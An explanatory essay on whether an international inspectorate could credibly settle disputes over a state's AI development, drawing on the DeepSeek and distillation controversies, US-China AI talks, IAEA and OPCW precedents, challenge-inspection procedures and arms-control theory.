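# Can an international body credibly adjudicate disputed claims about a state's AI capabilities?

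## What a dispute over a state's AI would be about, and who settles it now

An international inspectorate is a body that sends its own staff into countries to check whether states do what they say. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical arms. Artificial intelligence has no inspectorate, only proposals for one. But governments already accuse each other over how they build AI, and if they ever agree to limit it, some will accuse others of cheating. It is an open question whether an international body could adjudicate such a charge, that is, settle it with a finding that both sides, or at least most other states, accept.

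Suppose two great powers, State A and State B, have signed an agreement that bans certain AI models and requires each side to declare its large data centres. A announces that its intelligence services have caught B training a banned model at an undeclared site. It publishes a few satellite pictures but keeps the rest of its evidence secret to protect its sources. B denies the charge and says A wants a pretext for sanctions or an attack. Other powers' intelligence agencies then take sides, some supporting A and others B.

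Outsiders have to allow for the possibility that A is honest but wrong. In the spring of 2026 American forces came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly suggested, based on a chatbot's answer, that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials reread the report and found that AI had written at least part of it. This account, from TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), relies on unnamed sources.

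### Five claims in one accusation

An AI model consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers. Training sets these weights. Chips process enormous amounts of data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with the wanted output and adjusting the weights. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Engineers call the processing used for training and running a model "compute" and count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, so a copy fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

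A's accusation sounds like one statement. It contains at least five:

1. The site exists, and it is a data centre that B should have declared.
2. It holds a certain number of AI chips.
3. Those chips carried out a training run of a certain size.
4. The resulting model has a dangerous ability.
5. B's leaders intend to use it.

B could have built the site and never filled it with chips, or trained a huge model that turned out harmless. Proving one claim therefore does not prove the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

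The building is the easiest part to verify. A large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment, which A can observe with its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intercepts). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, similarly argues that large-scale AI development takes so much physical equipment that outsiders can monitor it more easily than they can monitor data or algorithms.

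Pictures of a data centre's roof do not show what is inside. The power supply limits the number of AI chips, but ordinary data centres also draw a lot of power. To count the chips, A needs sales and shipping records, an informant, or inspectors inside the building. B may also use chips in other countries, which even a perfect count of those on its own soil would miss. Chinese entities can rent computing power in overseas data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict their access to advanced chips there as well, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

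A chip count also doesn't show what the chips did. A hall of 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, would do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, which is enough for a very large training run. But the chips could equally have been used to answer customers' questions for those 90 days. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the operators' logs or instruments attached to the machines. The UN board's scientists describe tamper-detecting meters that could measure how much energy a chip uses and how it communicates with other chips over time, but say the meters could not reveal anything internal to the computation.

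A dangerous ability is even harder to establish. It requires a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something such as break into a computer network, and the testers need the model itself or at least a way to give it tasks. The size of the training run is a poor substitute, since even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. Somebody must also decide what level of ability counts as dangerous. Under an American executive order of June 2026, national security agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. There are good reasons for secrecy, because a published threshold could reveal what a government knows about attack and defence. But if A judges B's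 model by a secret threshold, B cannot know whether the model has crossed it, and no third party can check.

Most evidence of what B's leaders intend is outside the data centre, in documents, intercepted conversations and the memories of people who attended their meetings. An inspector on site might find circumstantial evidence, for instance that the army has connected the model to a targeting system.

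How much A has to prove depends on the wording of the ban. If the agreement forbids training runs above a certain size, A only has to prove the site, the chips and the run, and nobody has to test the model. If it forbids models that can do certain things, the size of the run is only weak evidence that the model can do them. Drafters who want a rule that inspectors can check will lean towards size, but such a rule forbids some harmless models and misses a small one that turns out to be dangerous.

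Investigators and governments also do different jobs with the same evidence. Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether a state's declaration or promise is true. Fact-finding establishes what happened, for example that a run of a certain size took place in that hall between March and June. Attribution establishes who did it, which here could be B's army, a private company that told nobody, or a foreign tenant who rented the chips, among others. A compliance judgment rules on whether B has broken the agreement. Member states usually make that ruling by a vote, and they can vote against the evidence. An inspectorate may have authority to find facts but not to name a culprit, and even if it names one, the member states may do nothing.

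### The quarrel over how Chinese models were trained

The United States and China have been having parts of this argument since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. In a technical report a few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. It wrote that the chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules. DeepSeek also wrote that the sum left out earlier research and trial runs, which much of the excited reaction overlooked.

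Americans disputed DeepSeek's account of both its chips and its cost. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred from China. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to get around the export controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither Wang nor the official published proof.

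Outsiders can test part of DeepSeek's account with arithmetic. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, or fragment of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. This is between a sixth and a third of the H800's rated speed, depending on the number format, which is not unusual. DeepSeek's figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they don't rule out other chips, which were the subject of the accusation. A would have the same problem with B, because a consistent declaration about one site is weak evidence about a site that B left out.

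The larger dispute of 2026 is about distillation, which AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) defines as training a model to mimic the output of a larger, more capable one. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about it. According to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the advisory's main charges were that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, on an industrial scale and "likely with Chinese government awareness". AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) lists the accused firms as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

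The agencies cited millions of exchanges with the American models as evidence. They wrote that the Chinese companies sent requests through several pathways to gain unauthorised access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The AI company Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against its Claude models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that none of these disclosures measures how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector. Without that measure, it is harder to judge how good Chinese developers are on their own.

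Beijing replied within a day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own technological strength, and the ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as Chan reported. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson called the charges groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had made a similar accusation against American companies in July, as AFP reported at the time.

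The Chinese replies are slightly in tension. Calling the charges groundless disputes the facts, while calling distillation common practice implies that it breaks no rule, whatever the facts are. A fact-finding body with access to the American companies' records could help test the factual denial. It could not settle the common-practice defence, because that requires a compliance judgment and the two states have no agreement to judge by. The agencies alleged a breach of the American companies' terms of use.

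The public case looks weakest on attribution. Records of requests show accounts and traffic patterns, but companies that route requests through intermediaries do so to hide that the requests are theirs. The agencies may well hold better evidence than they published. Linking the companies to the state is a further step, and the agencies claimed only that the state was likely aware of what the companies were doing.

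The distillation charge is easier to investigate than A's charge against B in one respect. The copying left traces on American servers, so the accuser already holds much of the evidence and could show it to a third party without anyone's permission. The evidence on an undeclared training run is inside B, and B controls access to it. Even so, no international body had the authority to ask for the American records, question the Chinese firms and publish a finding. Each government stood by its own account, and two and a half weeks later their leaders met and agreed to keep talking.

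### What exists in December 2026

US and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society analysis attributes this mainly to staffing, because both sides sent generalist diplomats and officials who were not backed by an institution with both technical knowledge of the most advanced models and authority over them.

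The current attempt grew out of trade negotiations. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue after the summit there in May 2026. China and the United States held the first session in September during their eighth round of economic talks, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the governments agreed to establish the dialogue, hold another exchange in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) printed the two official texts together, and they match almost word for word. The American text says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI, because that is President Trump's preferred name for the technology.

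The incident channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so it is a tool for self-reporting. A could perhaps use a similar channel to put its accusation to B, but B could repeat its public denial. As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and the November round of talks had not yet taken place.

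Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they include no enforcement or verification. Lonergan would judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to become a little less opaque and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard they could be worth having. A warning that an AI system has escaped its operators' control might keep the other side from mistaking the event for an attack, but it would not help establish whether a data center is training a banned model.

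EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the two governments also plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. This bears more directly on A and B, because a capability evaluation can persuade both sides only if both accept the test. It is unclear who would carry out the exchange. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that has also assessed Chinese models, has the deepest expertise in testing but no power over a model's release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports. According to the Asia Society account, China still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the most advanced models. If neither government has an office that can test a model and speak for the state about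 the result, an international inspectorate would struggle to find a counterpart in either capital.

The United States and China have issued only statements on military AI, and these do not quite match. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account contains no agreement on military use. The omission is not a denial, and short official summaries leave out a great deal. Still, nine days after the meeting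 neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The United States and China disagree about whether anyone else should be involved. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and its foreign ministry repeated that position on 28 September, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). A reporter at the same briefing mentioned that China had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. China's stated preference for the UN does not mean that it would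 let UN staff into a data centre, and nobody has yet tested whether it would.

In its brief on verification, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that outsiders could check some things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training models and running them. The board favours monitoring compute partly because its supply is concentrated: one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Under one proposal being discussed, developers would notify their own government or an international body before a very large training run, and compute providers would confirm the notice before granting access to the chips. This would work best against private companies that rent their chips, because a state that owns its data centre and means to cheat would have no separate provider to check its notice.

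For rival states, the scientists are drawn to verification built into the hardware. They write that such devices appeal most where it is hard to find a third party everyone trusts to do the auditing, which is a central problem in the dispute between A and B. But someone has to certify that the devices contain no hidden back doors. The brief calls for multilateral auditing to do this, so the rivals would still need auditors they both trust before they could rely on the devices. The experts' estimates for the whole approach range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The brief does not cover the political obstacles, and it presents the scientists' views, not the UN's.

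The other UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. They serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They could tell governments what the published science implies about a training run of the size A alleges, but they have no mandate to enter a site, demand records or rule on a state's conduct. The Security Council would have to create a new mission to send anyone to B's data centre against B's wishes, and any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto that.

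## The case for an international AI inspectorate

Supporters of an AI inspectorate want it to have staff and a right of entry before the first accusation, so that nobody has to win a Security Council vote during a dispute. Their main argument is that an accused state would find the inspectorate's report harder to dismiss than a rival's claim. When one state accuses another of cheating, other governments know that the accuser gains if they believe it. An organisation that answers to all of them gains much less.

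### Why rivals would pay for a neutral report

Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* that governments create permanent organisations, rather than deal with each other directly, because these offer centralisation and independence. A single staff with one set of procedures works more efficiently than every pair of states working separately, and if the staff has some autonomy, it can act as a neutral party in disputes. That autonomy is limited because powerful members can interfere with an organisation, ignore it or close it down. Supporters of an inspectorate therefore need to show only that its report would be less suspect than A's, even if the inspectorate isn't above politics.

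Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains when states will hand monitoring to a central body. Their choice depends on whether governments want to protect the victims of cheating, and on whether those victims can easily notice the cheating and tell who did it. An exporter that runs into an illegal trade barrier notices at once and complains to its own government, which can take the case to the World Trade Organization without needing inspectors to find the violation. When a state secretly builds a nuclear weapon, the victims are other states, which badly want to know but may notice nothing until the first test. Dai argues that this combination explains why states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so much money and authority.

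The American complaint about distillation resembles the trade case, because the companies found the traces on their own servers. A's charge is closer to the nuclear case. A banned model in B's data centre has no outside effect until somebody uses it, and even then the victim of a cyberattack may not know whose model was behind it. By Dai's reasoning, states that seriously want to ban such models should want a central monitor. But that reasoning concerns cost rather than trust. Central monitoring saves money when a treaty has many members, while two states can still watch each other.

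Iran shows what a neutral report can add. The first public accusation, in 2002, came from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which wanted to overthrow the government and was therefore an unreliable source. As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*, IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted for the Council's first round of sanctions in 2006. The comparison with AI fails when it comes to evidence, because inspectors in Iran could swab surfaces for uranium particles, whereas a finished training run leaves little behind except files, which the operator can delete.

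The IAEA confirmed the Iranian programme but had not discovered it. Wasil and colleagues also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate and which the Soviet Union violated with a secret weapons programme that defectors exposed. In both cases the first lead came from insiders or opponents. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) argued that national intelligence agencies are better than inspectors at finding early signs of hidden work, so inspectors need them to share what they find, although such sharing is controversial. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on A's intelligence for its first lead, which it would then check.

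### Access to the chips, and staff whom others believe

The AI policy researcher Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such a body would need access and credibility. With access, inspectors could follow the chip supply chain to the largest data centres, check that chips are not going missing and that nobody is smuggling weights out on thumb drives, and audit the AI systems there against agreed standards. Credibility means that nearly all parties believe the inspectors know their subject and care only about the facts. Brundage would build credibility through rigorous procedures, professional norms and a highly international staff, but warns, citing Iran, that a credible agency may still not prevent a war.

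Brundage thinks inspectors could track chips far more easily than nuclear material. The most advanced chips depend on two companies, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing them, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because it counts suppliers of chips but owners of weapons. Still, an inspectorate with TSMC's sales records would know roughly how many advanced chips the company had made and who bought them first. Later owners and users would be harder to trace, because buyers can resell chips, smuggle them or rent them out. TSMC's records also leave out the chips that China makes for itself, and American export controls give China a strong reason to make more of them.

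Forbidden activity is also easier to monitor when it is large. Brundage expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, because each costs billions of dollars. The top hundred would be much harder to track, and the top thousand harder still.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a state's nuclear programme. The IAEA compares what the state declares with what inspectors collect and what it learns from elsewhere, such as news reports or other governments, so a false declaration has to agree with all of this evidence to go undetected.

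Krawec gives collecting public information the highest rating for feasibility. The IAEA's software gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags each item by country and facility for an analyst to confirm or discard. Independent researchers could build the same kind of system for AI without any government's consent. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but a company can leave out anything it wants to hide.

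Krawec gives the lowest rating to the tool that would help most with A's accusation: a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the inventories of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. Krawec rates it low because no organisation has the power to demand such a list. Supporters of an inspectorate propose to create an organisation with that power, so the rating is no evidence that the tool would fail once the inspectorate existed.

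Chips might even be easier to count than nuclear material, because each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, while nuclear plants handle powders and solutions that are harder to measure exactly. But counting chips doesn't show how they were used. Uranium that is still in storage after six months is not in a bomb, but chips that never left the data center could have trained several banned models in that time. Inspectors would need some way to check what the chips did, a problem that the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* addresses under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

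### What earlier treaties suggest

Multilateral arms control treaties have used inspectors from international institutions about ten times as often as bilateral treaties have. After a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 (*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Inspectors came from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time in multilateral treaties and 4.9 percent of the time in bilateral treaties, which used inspectors from the other party 95 percent of the time.

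Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. The figures support the first reason better than the second, because they show how negotiators designed treaties, not whether anyone believed the inspectors. Easier coordination alone could explain the pattern. The tenfold ratio also rests on very few cases, since 4.9 percent of fewer than 99 mechanisms is at most four. If the agreement were only between A and B, the historical pattern would count against an inspectorate.

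Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties did. The IAEA has cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban has a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions. Remote monitoring suits AI because a training run can last months, while an inspector's visit lasts days.

The Uppsala team proposes a new organisation with three layers:

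- A monitoring network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that data centre operators volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a member state's request.
- Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

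The team also wants the treaty to protect national technical means. In the database, all ten clauses against interfering with them and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. If the treaty banned concealment, B would be in breach merely for disguising a data centre, and A's satellites might be able to show that it had done so. The network would be less help against an undeclared site, because B controls its own grid data and would be unlikely to volunteer measurements from a building it is hiding.

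Hiring the inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many people $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than the OPCW's whole budget of €83 million ($91 million). That is little compared with the price of the data centres, but governments do not reliably pay even for the OPCW's current budget. In November 2026 the OPCW was short of a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States was behind on its payments (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

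Most of the work may not need such expensive people. Technicians can count chips and check seals, and the inspectorate could keep its few top engineers for reading logs and testing models. Brundage also hopes for credible "AI auditors" that could take over part of the job. A and B would then have to agree on whose AI to use.

AI also changes much faster than chemistry. The OPCW's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, but the Uppsala team expects AI procedures to need continuous revision because capabilities advance every 6 to 24 months. When the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a technical change, it counts as approved unless a member objects within 90 days. An AI treaty could copy this shortcut, but B could object.

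### From accusation to inspection

The OPCW already has a detailed procedure for turning an accusation into a visit, the challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out the right to one, and the annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable. If A and B belonged to an AI treaty with the same rules, the case would go like this:

1. A can ask B for an explanation, which B owes within 10 days. A can also skip this step.
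2. A sends a request to the inspectorate's director-general and its executive council at the same time. It must give the location of the site, the rule it suspects B of breaking, and the information behind the suspicion.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three quarters of all its members, and neither A nor B may vote.
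4. B gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. None of them may be a citizen of A or B. A can propose an observer, and if B refuses, the final report records it.
5. B takes the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their landing, and they start watching the exits. The two sides can argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. B must let the team in no later than 108 hours after it landed.
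6. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours. B may cover sensitive equipment, but must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covers has nothing to do with the accusation.
7. The team reports the facts and how far B cooperated. All member states receive the report, and the council then considers whether B broke the rules and whether A abused its right to ask. If A did, the council can consider making it bear some of the cost.

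The third step appeals most to anyone who wants an inspectorate that great powers can't paralyse. The OPCW's council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If A and B both sat on such a council, neither could vote, and the inspection would go ahead if nine of the other 39 members refused to stop it. In the Security Council, one permanent member can block a mission.

The later steps fit AI less well. B could delay entry until five days after notice. In that time it could hardly get 100,000 chips past the inspectors at the gates, but it could delete logs and copy the model. Inspectors may check lorries leaving the site, but not people or their private cars, so an employee could carry the weights out in a pocket. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention the host may also log off its computers. This matters little at a chemical plant, where much of the evidence is in tanks and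 drains, but in a data centre the evidence is on the computers. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors faster entry and require the host to preserve computer records, and B could object that the same computers hold commercial and military secrets.

Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work even for chemical weapons. The procedure came into force in 1997, and by 2021 no state had used it. In 2018 the United States led a missile strike on facilities linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why Washington didn't request an inspection if it had such specific intelligence about the facilities. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against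 Ukrainian troops, but no official OPCW investigation followed (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

Sudan is a current test. *The Washington Post* has reported, based on videos, documents and messages, that the authorities there secretly stockpiled chlorine as a weapon. According to Sputnik, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 23 November 2026 that some of them had asked for explanations under Article IX. Dallafior offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports and called on states with relevant information to share it, but the process is still at the first step on the list.

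The Uppsala team's explanation is that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. The accuser probably decides that the effort is pointless because the patron can veto any punishment in the Security Council. The patron's vote on the inspection itself can't be the obstacle, since one vote out of 41 can't block it. Other plausible reasons are that the accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, may be inspected in return, and could make a guilty state look innocent if the inspectors find nothing.

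### Alarms that need no accuser

An automatic trigger would spare a small state from having to accuse a powerful one. A has already accused B, but the trigger would still give other governments a reason to inspect that doesn't depend on A's secret evidence.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, which is difficult to decide. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres once a month, or 12,000 checks a year. One site is cheating, and the network has a 90 percent chance of catching it within the year. How likely an alarm is to indicate cheating then depends on how often innocent sites set one off.

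| False alarms per check | False alarms per year | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 120 | under 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 43% |

At the highest rate, the inspectorate would do little except investigate false alarms. If each one took ten inspectors two weeks, including travel and the report, 120 a year would occupy about 55 inspectors full time, more than half as many as the OPCW has. Inspections could also cost the sites money. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its own accounts, a hall of 100,000 chips that sat idle for an 84-hour inspection would lose almost $17 million. Inspectors would try to keep the hall running, but the operator's customers might leave before they knew whether it would stop.

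The political damage is probably worse. After a dozen false alarms, State B could call the next alarm a malfunction or harassment, and other states might agree.

The inspectorate could reduce false alarms by acting only when power data and network traffic both looked wrong. If each gave a false alarm once in 100 checks, and these were independent, the two would coincide once in 10,000 checks. The actual rate would be higher because a big new customer raises both power use and traffic. The inspectorate could also ask the operator for an explanation before sending anyone, which would resolve many alarms without an inspection but give a guilty operator time to hide evidence.

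Even the nuclear test ban, from which the Uppsala team borrows the idea of a monitoring network, has no automatic inspections. Its sensors pick up earthquakes as well as explosions. Once the treaty is in force, a member state will have to request an inspection, and 30 of the 51 members of its executive council will have to approve it. An AI treaty could keep the automatic trigger and still limit the embarrassment by making visits routine. The IAEA, for example, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. If inspectors already come twice a year, a third visit implies little suspicion.

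### Inspectors in draft agreements

Some of these ideas appear in draft agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published one in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, would have been over the limit. A new technical body would oversee verification, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

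Sixteen such chips fit into two ordinary servers. If each chip ran at 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second, they would take about five years to reach the limit. The threshold is low to stop a cheat from spreading a large run over many small sites. But satellites cannot detect a site with only two servers, so the inspectors would depend on chip records and informants to find it.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a looser arrangement in 2025. Their treaty would require audits of models above a compute threshold. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development. This arrangement could start sooner because several governments already have such institutes. In a dispute, however, state A would have little reason to believe an institute that belonged to state B's government.

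## The case that rivals will trust only what they check themselves

Opponents of an inspectorate doubt that international staff would be much more convincing to A than an institute run by B's government. Some argue that a great power that believes its survival is at stake won't accept any outsider's finding. Others argue that rivals can check each other directly and don't need an outsider.

Great powers have rejected international rulings on much smaller matters. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal found that China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis, and China called the ruling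 null and void. Both disputes were more about law than secret facts. Neither country complied, though the rulings had some value because other governments still cite them.

If inspectors wrongly conclude that state B has no banned AI model, they lose their reputation, but B's rival, state A, may lose a war. State A's leaders may therefore act on a suspicion that the inspectors would consider far too weak to report.

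### Transparency against security

B has its own reason to resist, because inspectors see more than what they came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, A can attack B, build up its own arms, or offer B something in return for not arming. B can take the offer and still arm in secret, and B also decides whether to let monitors in. A deal has to meet two requirements:

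- **Transparency:** A must be likely enough to catch B that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security:** What A learns must not be so useful in a war or an arms race that A would rather exploit it than keep the deal.

The transparency requirement sets a minimum for the chance of catching a cheat, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If A's satellites and spies already provide that minimum chance, A does not need inspectors. Otherwise a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

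The minimum depends on what B stands to gain and lose. If B cares about the future as much as the present, Coe and Vaynman's condition becomes:

[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that one secret attempt to arm succeeds, t is the chance that A detects the attempt, G is how much more B gains from success than from being punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and S is the largest reward A can offer B for complying. The bracket is the chance that B loses this reward. Suppose p is 0.1, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10. The attempt is then worth 5 to B, and A needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting it. If G is 90, A needs at least a 78 percent chance.

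Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful attempt becomes known at once, because B gains bargaining power by revealing it. That is plausible for a missile, but a model that finds holes in A's computer networks may be most useful while A doesn't know about it. If success stays secret, B loses the reward only if the attempt is detected, and the minimum in the first example rises from 44 to 50 percent.

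The most inspection a state will accept depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on building the bombs. Production takes a few large plants, while a state could do the final work at many military bases and disguise its tests as ordinary explosives research. Inspectors would have to search those bases and might learn how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman also expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar impact, because ships are large and don't look like civilian goods.

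*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. A large AI data centre is as visible as a shipyard, but the same chips can serve customers, train a banned model or run the army's software. Inspecting a commercial data centre would mostly endanger trade secrets. Inspecting a military one could show a rival what to bomb or hack, but the inspected state would be most likely to hide a military model there.

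If monitoring revealed nothing useful beyond whether B was cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however quickly B could arm. A would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. So the obstacle to a deal is that A cannot promise to ignore what else its inspectors learn, rather than that cheating is too tempting or that the rivals hate each other too much.

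Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They made no such agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have exposed how few military supplies it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that inspections would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

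The Cold War followed the same pattern. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets. The superpowers later limited missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on mobile missiles, and Moscow refused. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either.

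These cases are good evidence that governments worry about inspection, but weaker evidence that this worry stops agreements. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, which also include Iraq. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared inspections there would help his enemies overthrow him. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also say that inspectors would endanger its secrets. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

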